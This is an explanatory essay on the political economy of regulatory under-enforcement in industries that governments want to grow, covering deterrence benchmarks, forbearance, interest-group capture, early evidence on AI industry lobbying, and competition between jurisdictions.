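# Why governments under-enforce regulation of industries they want to grow

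## What it means to under-enforce a rule

A government under-enforces a rule when it applies the rule less than the rule's stated aim requires. This happens in many fields, from tax to building permits, but it is hardest to explain in industries that the government is also trying to make larger or more competitive. Governments have both promoted and regulated nuclear power, offshore oil, aviation and artificial intelligence. Typically, a legislature passes a safety rule and ministers announce it, but the authority responsible for enforcing it gets few staff, opens few cases, or settles for fines that barely affect a large firm.

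Under-enforcement seems odd, because a government that did not want a rule could have declined to write it, and one that did want it would seem to have no reason to hold back. Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021), in *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, report that scholars have traditionally explained it by saying that the state is too weak to enforce its laws or that lawbreakers have bribed or captured officials. They think these explanations are incomplete, since strong states also leave some laws unenforced, and the same agency may be strict at one time and lax at another. They also stress that enforcement is hard to observe. A vote on a statute is public, but a decision not to inspect a plant is hard to detect, because an outsider would first have to know that the plant was breaking the law. In principle, then, a government can promise the public safety while quietly sparing the industry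 the cost of providing it.

### Where enforcement can weaken

Enforcing a statute takes at least six steps. Officials have to name an authority with power over the firms, fund it, inspect the firms, open a case when they find a breach, impose a sanction, and collect it. A government that wants to be lenient with an industry only needs to interfere with one of these steps.

Naming the authority responsible for enforcing a rule matters because where no office has the job, no official has failed to do it. In *Forbearance*, the political scientist Alisha Holland followed squatting cases through the legal process in Bogotá and Lima. No single institution in Lima was responsible for monitoring land invasions, so she had to piece together the number of detected cases from a ministry, a state property agency and the district governments. Cases also dropped out at later stages. The Attorney General's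 Office had open cases covering an estimated 4,500 illegal occupations, while officials reported 212 evictions. Evictions that needed a local mayor's help almost never went ahead.

The most convenient way to under-enforce a rule is to limit the enforcing agency's budget. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, George Stigler (1974) observed that legislators find it much easier to adjust an agency's appropriation from year to year than to amend a statute. He thought this flexibility desirable because it lets a community revise a policy at the margin. But he added in a footnote that regulated businesses may lobby to limit the appropriation, and can also load the agency with costly work that forces it to drop other controls.

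Collecting the fine is the last step in enforcement. In standard economic models, a fine is a costless transfer of money, but Polinsky and Shavell (2005) concede in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that in practice the state must pay to find and seize the assets of an offender who resists. A firm still contesting a well-publicized fine years later has so far paid mainly its lawyers' fees.

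### Three benchmarks

Calling enforcement insufficient means comparing it with a standard. Three standards are in common use, and the same case can count as under-enforcement by one but not by another.

The simplest standard is the letter of the law, which an authority fails to meet whenever a breach goes unsanctioned. Almost every authority fails this test almost all the time. Dewey and colleagues describe full enforcement as the exception, because it requires both wide public acceptance of the rule and an enforcer equipped to find every violation. This standard is therefore a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong.

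Deterrence is a more forgiving benchmark. The question here is whether firms have reason to comply, however many past breaches went unpunished. Let *G* be what a firm gains by breaking the rule, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the firm ends up paying it. A firm that cares only about its expected profit complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

The left-hand side is the expected punishment. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100. Suppose a manufacturer would save 50 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is 600 million. Compliance then pays only if *p* is above 50/600, or about 8.3 percent.

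That target is harder to reach than it looks, because *p* is the product of the rates at several stages of enforcement. Suppose inspectors find 40 percent of breaches, officials open a case on half of those, and half of the cases end in a fine that the firm pays in full. Then *p* is 10 percent and the manufacturer runs the test. If a budget cut reduces the share of breaches that inspectors find to 30 percent, *p* drops to 7.5 percent and the manufacturer skips the test, even though the statute, the maximum fine and the prosecutors' conduct have not changed. If the manufacturer expects a court to halve the fine on appeal, the *p* needed to deter it doubles to about 16.7 percent.

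A legislature can raise the fine and save on inspectors, but only up to a point. Polinsky and Shavell note that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, so some offenders remain underdeterred whatever the statute allows. Stigler worried about marginal deterrence: if the penalty for a small breach is already ruinous, a firm that has committed one has nothing more to lose by committing a large one. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, also reports an older view, held by people with judicial experience, that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its size. The simple condition treats the two as interchangeable. It also leaves out reputation, which may keep some firms honest at a much lower *p*.

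The remaining benchmark is net social benefit. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should let go unpunished, and answered that it should choose the numbers that minimise total social loss. Polinsky and Shavell measure net benefit as the benefits people get from their behaviour minus what they spend on avoiding harm, the harm they still cause, and the cost of catching violators and imposing sanctions. In their example, a firm can dump a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. If hauling costs more than the harm from dumping, dumping is the best outcome, and a fine equal to the harm will produce it when the state catches every violator. When the state catches only some violators, the fine has to be proportionally higher, so Stigler multiplies the appropriate penalty by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a violator is caught.

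The corresponding advice for the agency is to keep spending on enforcement until another dollar prevents only a dollar of damage. This is hard to check because it requires knowing how much the damage would change if the budget did. Stigler gave the example of the US Secret Service, which reported that counterfeit money had cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967 and which spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing counterfeiting. The loss was small partly because of that spending, so an outlay of some $8.5 million against a loss of $1.66 million does not show that the agency over-enforced.

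Economists disagree about whether this benchmark should count the offender's gain as a gain to society, and the answer matters for safety rules. Polinsky and Shavell count it, while Stigler doubted that a society that has outlawed an activity places any value on the profits from it. If the 50 million saved by skipping a safety test counts, light enforcement can be efficient whenever the test prevents less harm than that. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for strict enforcement is stronger if the saving is excluded.

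The manufacturer example shows that enforcement can meet one benchmark and fail another. An authority that catches every firm and fines each one 5 million satisfies the letter of the law but deters nobody, since a firm that pays the fine still keeps the 50 million it saved. Another authority catches one firm in ten and fines it 600 million. The expected fine is 60 million, which deters every firm that stands to gain less than that. A firm with more at stake will take the risk and probably get away with it, so this authority meets the deterrence benchmark for most of the industry but fails the letter of the law. Finally, suppose nobody enforces the rule, and skipping the test saves 50 million while causing only 20 million of harm. This fails the first two benchmarks but meets the net social benefit benchmark, at least if the firm's savings count.

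So a charge of under-enforcement means little until the person making it names the benchmark. For safety rules, deterrence is probably the easiest of the three benchmarks to apply. An outsider can roughly estimate a firm's gain from breaking the rule, the fine, and the chance of paying it, whereas the expected harm from a rare accident may be uncertain by orders of magnitude.

### Things that resemble under-enforcement

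Under-enforcement is a gap between a rule and its application, so a weak rule that officials apply in full is not under-enforced, even if it leaves the public badly protected. A legislature that exempts some firms or postpones a rule's starting date is not under-enforcing the rule either. It has openly changed the law, and voters can hold it to account for that.

Symbolic laws, which legislators pass for the credit and never expect anyone to apply, are more of a borderline case. Measured against its stated aim, such a law is under-enforced from its first day, but the reason is how it came to be passed rather than anything the enforcer did later. Bozçağa and Holland (2018), in *Enforcement Process Tracing*, identify a further variant they call dilution, in which politicians undercut what the regulation was meant to achieve instead of withholding enforcement.

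Cooperative enforcement is the practice most likely to be mistaken for under-enforcement. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, distinguish a legalistic style, in which inspectors apply notices and fines strictly by the book, from an accommodative one, in which they seek compliance through advice, education and negotiation. Responsive enforcement combines the two. Inspectors cooperate as long as the firm does, and impose sanctions, often in rising steps, when it breaks the rules. An agency that works this way may issue very few fines because most firms fix problems after a warning, or because it never goes beyond warnings. The two cases differ in whether a firm that ignores the advice actually faces tougher action.

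Public records often cannot show whether a rule is under-enforced. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining* explains that American bank supervisors act mostly through confidential messages to banks, and that only a severe problem leads to a formal action the public can see. Even when actions are public, Holland points out in *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, the same number of them is consistent with perfect control of a few offences or weak control of a great many. Stigler mocked the US Federal Trade Commission because it could report that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles, but had no criterion for judging whether that was too much or too little.

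### Unable or unwilling

Governments may under-enforce a rule because they lack enforcement capacity, meaning staff, money, expertise, information and legal powers. A competing explanation is that officials could enforce the rule but choose not to. The most careful account of that choice is Holland's *Voting for Forbearance* (2015), which defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law".

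Her definition has three parts. The state must have the capacity to punish the offence; if it lacks the personnel or the budget, the result is ordinary weak enforcement. A political actor must decide not to use that capacity. The decision must also be reversible, so that offenders still believe they could be punished. Amnesty and legalisation don't meet this last condition, because the state formally gives up its right to enforce. Neither does long neglect, because a state that has stopped collecting information about an area cannot easily start enforcing there again. Her example is President Obama's decision in 2012 to suspend the deportation of young people who had come to the United States illegally as children. The immigration authorities had the agents, the money and a clear legal order to deport them, and the next president could have reversed the policy.

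Dewey and colleagues argue that under-enforcement gives officials power over whoever benefits from it, since they can start enforcing the rule again whenever they like. A firm that depends on this tolerance has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, and the government has a reason to prefer tolerating violations to repealing the rule.

Holland distinguishes forbearance from weakness by testing whether enforcement varies with political incentives when resources do not. After controlling for district budgets, she found that poor districts ran 78 percent fewer operations per street vendor than richer ones in Lima, and 73 percent fewer in Santiago. Her evidence concerns mayors who court poor voters by leaving vendors and squatters alone, and this electoral mechanism may not apply to large firms. Her definition of forbearance still applies to industry, but the test of capacity is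 harder to use there because, as she admits, a government can withdraw resources in order to avoid enforcing. An agency with six inspectors cannot do the work of sixty, but the government may have kept it understaffed for that reason.

### What insulation consists of

Politicians can practise forbearance only if they can influence the enforcer. An insulated agency is one whose appointments, budget, staff and case decisions lie beyond the easy reach of ministers, legislators and firms. In concrete terms this comes down to a handful of legal provisions:

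- Fixed terms for the agency's heads, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, so that a minister cannot dismiss someone for opening an awkward case.
- A protected budget, for instance from a levy or a multi-year grant, which blocks the yearly adjustment that Stigler described. A levy on the industry brings its own risk, since the agency's income then grows with the industry.
- Staff whom the agency itself hires and promotes, rather than officials on loan from a ministry to which they will return.
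- Separate legal personality, which lets the agency own assets, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.
- The final say over individual cases, subject to the courts and to no minister.

Agencies have these features in varying degrees, and lacking one can make the others much less useful. An agency head with a secure term can decide cases freely, but without money the agency has no staff time to investigate them. Independence from ministers also does not guarantee strict enforcement, since an agency may still defer too much to the firms it deals with every week.

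### The competing explanations

Short (2020), in *The politics of regulatory enforcement and compliance*, found that scholars almost universally agree that politics affects enforcement but agree very little on how. Lenient enforcement in industries that governments want to grow has seven main explanations, and more than one may be true of the same agency. First, firms organise against enforcement while the people a rule protects mostly do not, and at the extreme the industry captures the regulator and steers regulation towards its own interest. Second, countries and states are lenient in order to attract firms or keep them from leaving. Third, governments use selective leniency as a tool of industrial policy. Fourth, legislators prefer to keep control of enforcement and so rarely create insulated agencies, which leaves them with a commitment problem because people doubt they will stay strict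 once leniency suits them better. Fifth, agencies with a dual mandate to promote and police an industry neglect the policing. Sixth, enforcers lack the staff and expertise to do more. Seventh, light enforcement is sound policy because stricter enforcement would cost more than the harm it prevented.

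## Organised firms and unorganised beneficiaries

A safety rule usually imposes costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits across a large public. Political economists have argued since the 1960s that small groups can act on a shared interest far more easily than large ones, so officials hear more from people who want a rule relaxed than from people it protects. This is the most familiar explanation of lenient enforcement, but it is easy to overstate.

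### Why small groups organise more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that collective-action problems get worse as a group grows. When a group wins a shared benefit, members who did nothing to win it enjoy it too, so each has a reason to free ride and leave the effort to others. If everyone does so, the group wins nothing. In a large group, each member's share of the gain is small, one more contribution hardly changes the result, and nobody notices a shirker. In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify undertaking the whole effort alone. The argument applies to any group with a common aim, including governments that would all prefer strict rules but fear losing firms to each other.

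Suppose a new safety duty costs each of five firms 20 million a year and is worth 4 a year to each of 50 million people. The firms together lose 100 million a year and the public gains 200 million. Suppose a campaign of lobbyists, lawyers and commissioned studies costs 5 million and has an even chance of persuading the government to leave the duty unenforced for a year. The campaign gives each firm an expected saving of 10 million, so a single firm would pay for all of it. If the five firms split the bill, each pays 1 million for the same expected saving.

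A campaign of the same size to defend the duty would need only 0.10 from each member of the public. But someone who keeps her 0.10 still benefits from the duty if the campaign succeeds, and her 0.10 would not save a failing one. Just finding out that the duty exists would probably take time worth more than 4 to her. Anthony Downs, another economist of the period, called voters in this position rationally ignorant.

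The firms' advantage comes from their small number as well as their money. If the same 100 million cost were spread across 5,000 workshops at 20,000 each, no workshop would pay 5 million for a campaign, and the workshops would have a free-rider problem too. Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this problem by selling members-only benefits, such as insurance or technical advice, and using the dues to lobby.

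### What politicians gain from each side

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) used this logic to explain how small groups get their way in a democracy where everyone can vote. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Unlike shoppers, who choose every day among things they care about, voters choose every few years on everything at once, and those with no interest in a question count as much as those with a great deal. Parties therefore miss weak preferences, even ones that millions of people share. They also need money and campaign workers, which an industry can supply. If a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will fund a more obliging successor. Stigler doubted that anyone could hold a seat with only the gratitude of people who oppose oil import quotas, farm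 subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards.

Stigler's own evidence was modest. He compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long and trucks competed with them less, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, so a regulator who cared only about the public might have set similar limits.

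Sam Peltzman, an economist at Chicago like Stigler, revised the picture of one-sided victory in 1976. In his model, as Carrigan and Coglianese summarise it, a rational regulator seeks the outcome that wins the most political support from all the groups involved, so no industry gets everything it wants. It is simple to adapt this to enforcement. Let *e* be the level of enforcement, *B*(*e*) its benefit to the public and *C*(*e*) its cost to the firms. Suppose a politician gains *a* units of support for every million of public benefit and loses *k* units for every million that the firms pay. Support is highest where

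*a* × *B*′(*e*) = *k* × *C*′(*e*),

with *B*′ and *C*′ standing for the benefit and cost of slightly more enforcement. An official who followed the net social benefit benchmark would continue until *B*′ equalled *C*′. If firms respond to a million four times as strongly as the public does, *k* is 4*a*, and the politician stops at a point where further enforcement would still bring the public four times what it costs the firms. The duty in the example is worth twice its cost, so if the choice is to enforce it fully or not at all, the politician enforces it only when *k* is below 2*a*.

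In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. These types help show where *k* will be high relative to *a*.

| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little each |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against organised losers, as with many safety and pollution rules |
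| **Many people pay a little each** | Client politics: a group wins a favour at everyone's expense, as with import quotas | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with broad social insurance |

Most of Stigler's cases are client politics. Passing a safety rule normally takes entrepreneurial politics, in which a legislator, journalist or campaigner takes up the public's cause and earns votes or a reputation for it. Leaving that rule unenforced, however, is client politics, because each firm quietly receives a favour worth 20 million at a cost to the public of 4 per person. The same rule can therefore pass with wide publicity and then go unenforced without anyone having changed their mind about it.

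### After the law passes

Peltzman later made a similar distinction between creating a regulator and running one. In his essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), he concedes that industries often resist new regulation, as they did the consumer, labour and environmental reforms of the twentieth century. But once the regulation exists, the industry usually plays a prominent part in what the agency does.

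One reason is that public attention falls after the vote. Campaigners can organise around the date of a vote, but not around thousands of small enforcement decisions, most of which they never see. The campaigner who roused the public moves on to another cause, while each firm still has 20 million at stake every year. Peltzman adds that interest groups invest in learning how to deal with a particular agency, and a group funded by small donations can rarely match that investment. In the equation above, *a* shrinks while *k* stays roughly the same.

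The decisions also become more technical. Officials have to settle what counts as an adequate test, how much measurement error to tolerate, and whether a design change needs fresh approval. Any of these can cost or save a firm millions, but none would attract much public interest. The firm's engineers know the product better than the inspectors do, and the public often has no representative present. Still, Carrigan and Coglianese warn that at some agencies firms may find it easier to influence the writing of standards than their enforcement. An inspectorate with fixed routines could well be harder to lobby than a committee drafting a new standard.

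The imbalance is greater when the harm is rare, distant or impossible to trace to particular victims. Suppose the 4 per person in the example is the value of a one-in-a-million reduction in the yearly risk of death, with each life valued at 4 million. Across 50 million people, that reduction prevents 50 deaths a year, but the people saved will never know they were saved, so they cannot form an association or give evidence to a committee. If a leaking plant instead did the same 200 million of harm to a town of 50,000, each resident would have 4,000 at stake and would know their neighbours. People not yet born are in a worse position than either group because they cannot vote or donate. And if an accident is likely only once in thirty years, the official who relaxes the inspections will probably have left before it happens.

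Visible victims can make regulators stricter. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, writes that the US Food and Drug Administration paused a Covid-19 vaccine after seven cases of blood clotting in seven million doses. He thinks the pause was a mistake caused by the agency's incentives, because officials suffer badly if a few people die from a product they allowed but not if thousands catch a disease it would have prevented. Collective-action theory therefore explains lax enforcement better where harm is hard to attribute than where each failure has a named victim and an obvious culprit.

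### Routes of influence

Firms can influence an enforcer in several ways, which differ in how much evidence they leave. Lobbying is the most direct. It includes private meetings, testimony and legal submissions, and it can target a single case or the agency's next budget. Campaign money works indirectly, through the elected legislators who fund the inspectors. Stigler suspected that much of the payment to legislators was legal. Every business employs lawyers, so a firm can reward a legislator who is a lawyer by hiring his practice, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who is a doctor.

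The movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates, often called the revolving door, can soften enforcement without any explicit bargain. An inspector who hopes to work for a firm has a reason not to antagonise it, and one who came from the industry may share its habits. In principle, the hope of an industry job could also make an inspector stricter, if firms pay well for people who have shown they know the rules.

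Dependence on industry information is harder to avoid. An agency that learns about a product mainly from its maker sees what the maker chooses to disclose, and firms can withhold results, select the flattering ones, or send more material than officials can read. Finally, officials may come to see things as the industry does. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, calls this "epistemic capture" in Lancieri and colleagues' collection. The regulators he describes feel no pressure but believe only part of the truth because of whom they listen to. There is no payment to trace, and officials who share the industry's outlook will sincerely deny any influence.

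### Early evidence from AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked which of these routes AI companies were using in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American civil society organisations and four with European or British ones. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks.

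Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Interviewees used the term to mean steering the debate towards some problems and away from others, for instance by telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already important. Most experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed firms using regulation to hold back competitors.

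Even so, most of the interviewees did not believe that the industry had captured American AI policy. They named 14 different goals that regulation ought to serve, so they could not easily have agreed on a test for capture. Wei and colleagues also heard relatively little about enforcement, because no general-purpose AI rules were yet being enforced in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. One interviewee worried about precedent, saying that regulators had let technology companies break older laws for as long as ten years because they neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to respond. On that account, weak enforcement capacity contributed at least as much to the failure as industry pressure did. The study's 17 interviews can identify routes of influence that informed outsiders noticed in early 2024, but they cannot show how well any route worked.

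US federal agencies generally invite written comments from the public before they make a rule. A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined this route using the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten agencies. It excluded form letters and submissions of under two pages, which left 2,664 comments, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If firms use comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, their comments should cite the most sources.

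For comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of commenter except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies about 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses did not differ reliably from other commenters in how often they cited themselves. Thirty-eight businesses, trade associations, universities and civil society organisations produced 55 percent of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

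That conclusion is limited because they did not measure whether any comment changed a regulator's decision. Counting citations also misses the information that gives a firm its advantage, such as unpublished test results or the cost of a safety measure, for which there may be no source to cite. Public comments are also the most open of the routes, since anyone can send one and anyone can usually read them. A firm that prefers to make its case in a private meeting does not need to cite sources, and decisions about individual enforcement cases normally involve no public comment period.

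### When concentrated interests lose

Organised firms lose quite often, at least when governments write rules. Sunstein gives several examples from his time in office, including a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new American cars. Car makers strenuously opposed the rule, which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Congress had ordered it in a statute named after a small boy killed by a reversing car, which suggests that a rule has a much better chance when the public can picture a victim.

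Firms in the same industry may also disagree about enforcement. If one of the five firms in the example above already meets the safety duty, it gains from strict enforcement, which would force its four rivals to spend the same 20 million. It also has the money and expertise to report their breaches. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that large AI companies might want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. Heavy compliance costs can also help large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives Peltzman's examples of drug approval, where established companies bear the expense far more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to exit. Politics can favour small firms too. Stigler found that under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received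 quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. An industry's firms are therefore most likely to unite when enforcement would cost them all about the same and none has yet complied.

Political entrepreneurs can sometimes make up for the public's lack of organisation. In 2014 the comedian John Oliver criticised the US Federal Communications Commission's plans for broadband on television. According to Susan Dudley, a former regulatory official writing in Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the commission then received almost 80,000 nearly identical comments, compared with 3,000 the week before, and later imposed the stricter regulation that Oliver's viewers wanted. Two years later it proposed to repeal that regulation. The comments may not fully explain why the commission imposed it, since large companies such as Netflix and Amazon also wanted it, and Tran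 and colleagues cite research finding that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

Changing circumstances can weaken a lobby without anyone organising against it. In 1971 Peltzman sat on a government committee that wanted to let American railways and truckers compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan failed. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was a national problem, and a bankrupt railway was costing Congress billions. Ford made the same reform his economic advisers' highest priority, and within five years every item was law.

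Disasters change the politics faster, because they make the victims identifiable and draw many people's attention at once. The American drug law of 1938 followed more than a hundred deaths from a single medicine, and the law of 1962 followed birth defects caused abroad by the sedative thalidomide. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter notes that established drug companies fought both laws, although they stood to benefit from the barriers the laws raised against newcomers. Carrigan and Coglianese observe that after nearly every major disaster, elected officials reorganise the responsible agency or create a new one. But attention fades, and an agency needs money and support every year, so disasters are more likely to produce laws and new agencies than to sustain the inspections that follow.

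### Does lenient enforcement require capture?

Critics often infer that an industry captured its regulator from the fact that the agency was lenient and the industry gained. Stigler encouraged this inference by writing that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that a critic has to say what the public interest required, show that the regulator moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Few accusations of capture establish the last point.

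Carpenter explains in Lancieri and colleagues' collection why an outcome that favours an industry is, by itself, weak evidence of capture. An agency has more data on old firms than on new ones, so a regulator who cared only about the public would be less uncertain about the old firms and might scrutinise them less. From outside, this looks like forbearance towards the established industry. Carpenter and his co-authors found that such a model fitted the Food and Drug Administration's behaviour far better than Stigler's did. He and Moss do think that firms can weaken a sound rule by getting an agency to apply it less strictly. But Carpenter regards this as difficult to prove, and suspects that people often say "capture" when they mean that they dislike the outcome.

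Stigler's theory needs some adjustment to explain an unenforced safety rule. The industries he studied wanted regulation because it kept rivals out and prices up. The political scientist Steven Vogel, writing for the University of Chicago's blog ProMarket, points out that banks instead pressed for the repeal of the law separating commercial from investment banking, and lobbied against regulating derivatives. He calls this deregulatory capture. It is harder to diagnose than the kind Stigler studied. When a regulator limits entry or fixes prices, economists can reasonably presume that consumers lose, but the harm from a skipped safety test may not appear for decades. Vogel also thinks that industries often face stronger public-interest lobbies over health, safety and the environment than over prices, so the public may be less weak in these areas than in Stigler's cases.

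A government that already wants an industry to grow may under-enforce without being captured. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture excludes bad policies that arise without industry influence. A minister who has promised voters investment and jobs, for example, treats the firms' 100 million as a cost to herself before any lobbying, so *k* in the equation is high from the start. The public's lack of organisation still matters, because 50 million people with 4 each at stake will seldom notice her leniency, let alone punish it. Unorganised beneficiaries may therefore matter more to persistent under-enforcement than organised firms do.

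The government's wishes are hard to separate from the industry's, since firms help shape what ministers believe about growth. An official who sincerely accepts the argument about an arms race with China will enforce the rules less strictly without further lobbying, and nobody may be able to say where the belief came from. The distinction still matters when choosing remedies. Lobbying registers, limits on donations and waiting periods before officials join the industry can all reduce a firm's influence over a regulator, but they do much less when the government would have been lenient anyway.

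## Competition between countries and states for the industry

A government may enforce rules leniently even when the industry has not lobbied it, because it fears that strict enforcement will drive firms to a rival country or state. Governments then face the kind of collective-action problem that Olson described. Political scientists call it regulatory competition when jurisdictions change their rules or enforcement to attract or keep firms, and a race to the bottom when the changes all weaken regulation.

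### Why each government relaxes

Suppose countries A and B have the same safety rule and each host half of an industry. Half of the industry is worth 2 to its host in jobs and taxes, and strict enforcement is worth another 1 to the host's residents in accidents avoided. If only one country enforces strictly, the whole industry moves to the other. The table shows what each country gets, with A's payoff first.

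| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. Whatever B does, A does better by being lax, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without regulatory capture or indifference to safety, since both governments value safety at 1 throughout.

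The result depends on how readily firms move. Let *m* be the value of the business that shifts when one country is lax and the other strict. Relaxing leaves a country better off by *m* in business and worse off by 1 in safety, so it is worthwhile only if *m* is above 1. In the table, *m* is 2. If *m* were 0.5, a country that relaxed alone would get 2.5 instead of 3, and both countries would stay strict.

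For this competition to weaken enforcement, firms must be able to move or credibly threaten to. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, David Konisky (2007) points out that some firms cannot easily leave because they have expensive plants or depend on nearby resources and workers, and that regulators probably take this into account. The gains from hosting the firms must also be local. A small or struggling economy gains more from one extra factory than a large one does.

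Governments are more tempted to relax enforcement when some of the harm falls on outsiders. If half of the accident harm in the example fell abroad, each government would count only 0.5 of it and would relax enforcement even for an *m* of 0.6. American air pollution fits this pattern. Plants near state borders, whose emissions often drift into the next state, break the federal rules more often than other plants.

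Defenders of competition between jurisdictions argue that if all the harm stays at home, a government that relaxes enforcement may be making a trade its residents want. A poor region, for example, may reasonably accept more risk in return for jobs. A government that cannot offer lax enforcement can also offer tax cuts instead, which cost its residents something too. These arguments are reasonable for a local nuisance but much weaker when an accident could hurt people in many countries.

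Governments competing for an industry will usually find it easier to relax enforcement than to relax the law, because missed inspections attract less notice than a vote. An agency can also spare a single firm that is threatening to leave. Sometimes a government can relax only enforcement, because a higher level of government has set the minimum standard. But leniency attracts only firms that know about it, so quiet leniency may be better at keeping an industry than at attracting one.

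### Whether American states compete through enforcement

Under American pollution law, the federal government sets minimum standards. States can apply for authority to enforce them, and those that receive it do most of the enforcement. Konisky reports that in 2003 state agencies carried out 96 percent of inspections and 88 percent of punitive actions under the Clean Water Act. Almost half of the senior state agency officials he surveyed believed that firms considered enforcement important when deciding where to build.

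Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) covers state enforcement of the federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. The basic model in this line of research is

*E* = *δ* × *C* + other factors,

where *E* is a state's enforcement in a given year and *C* is the average enforcement of the states it competes with. If *δ* is above zero, states move in the same direction as their competitors. In his companion paper, which uses the same data, Konisky measured enforcement both by inspections per regulated facility and by enforcement actions per facility. He took a state's competitors to be the other states in its economic region, and gave more weight to those with larger populations.

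Neighbours influence each other at the same time, so a simple correlation would overstate the effect. To avoid this, Konisky used only the part of competitors' enforcement that he predicted from their income, population, density and urbanisation. He also controlled for the governor's party, unemployment, the state's finances and permanent differences between states.

Konisky found clear evidence that states respond to their competitors, but not in the way a race to the bottom requires. In such a race, a state should relax enforcement when its competitors are laxer and do nothing when they are stricter, because it already has the advantage. Konisky found that states tightened enforcement in response to stricter competitors as well as relaxing it in response to laxer ones. In the companion paper, he tested whether the states with most reason to fear losing firms behaved differently. States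 with smaller economies were modestly more responsive, but slow growth, mobile industry and pollution-intensive industry did not have the predicted effect.

The political scientist Neal Woods got a different result for surface mining. His *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) compared each state's enforcement with that of its regional competitors. As Konisky summarises the study, states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors' but not when it was laxer, as the theory predicts. Konisky and Woods later examined surface mining and air pollution over 35 years in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found robust evidence of this lopsided pattern in both. The pattern in mining was stronger under Republican presidents.

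The joint study deserves more weight than Konisky's first one because it covers more than twice as many years and because one of its authors had earlier found the opposite. Mining provides some of the best evidence for the theory. Although a coal seam cannot move, a mining company can choose which seam to open next, and states compete to be chosen.

The theory does not hold everywhere. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) examined labour standards in most countries over almost three decades and found no evidence that competition for exports had lowered them. The American studies also measure how enforcement in one state changes relative to others, not whether it is sufficient. A state that inspects less after its neighbour does may still deter most violations.

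### Rules that follow the customer

Regulatory competition is much weaker when a rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. Moving the factory no longer avoids the rule, so *m* falls towards zero. A firm can still stop selling there, but leaving a large market is expensive. If compliance costs 20 million a year, a firm will leave a market that earns it 10 million, but not one that earns it 300 million.

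In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can raise regulatory standards, which he called the California effect. His best-known example is California's strict limits on car exhaust, which applied to any manufacturer that wanted to sell cars there. Once manufacturers had paid to meet the limits, they had less reason to oppose similar ones elsewhere.

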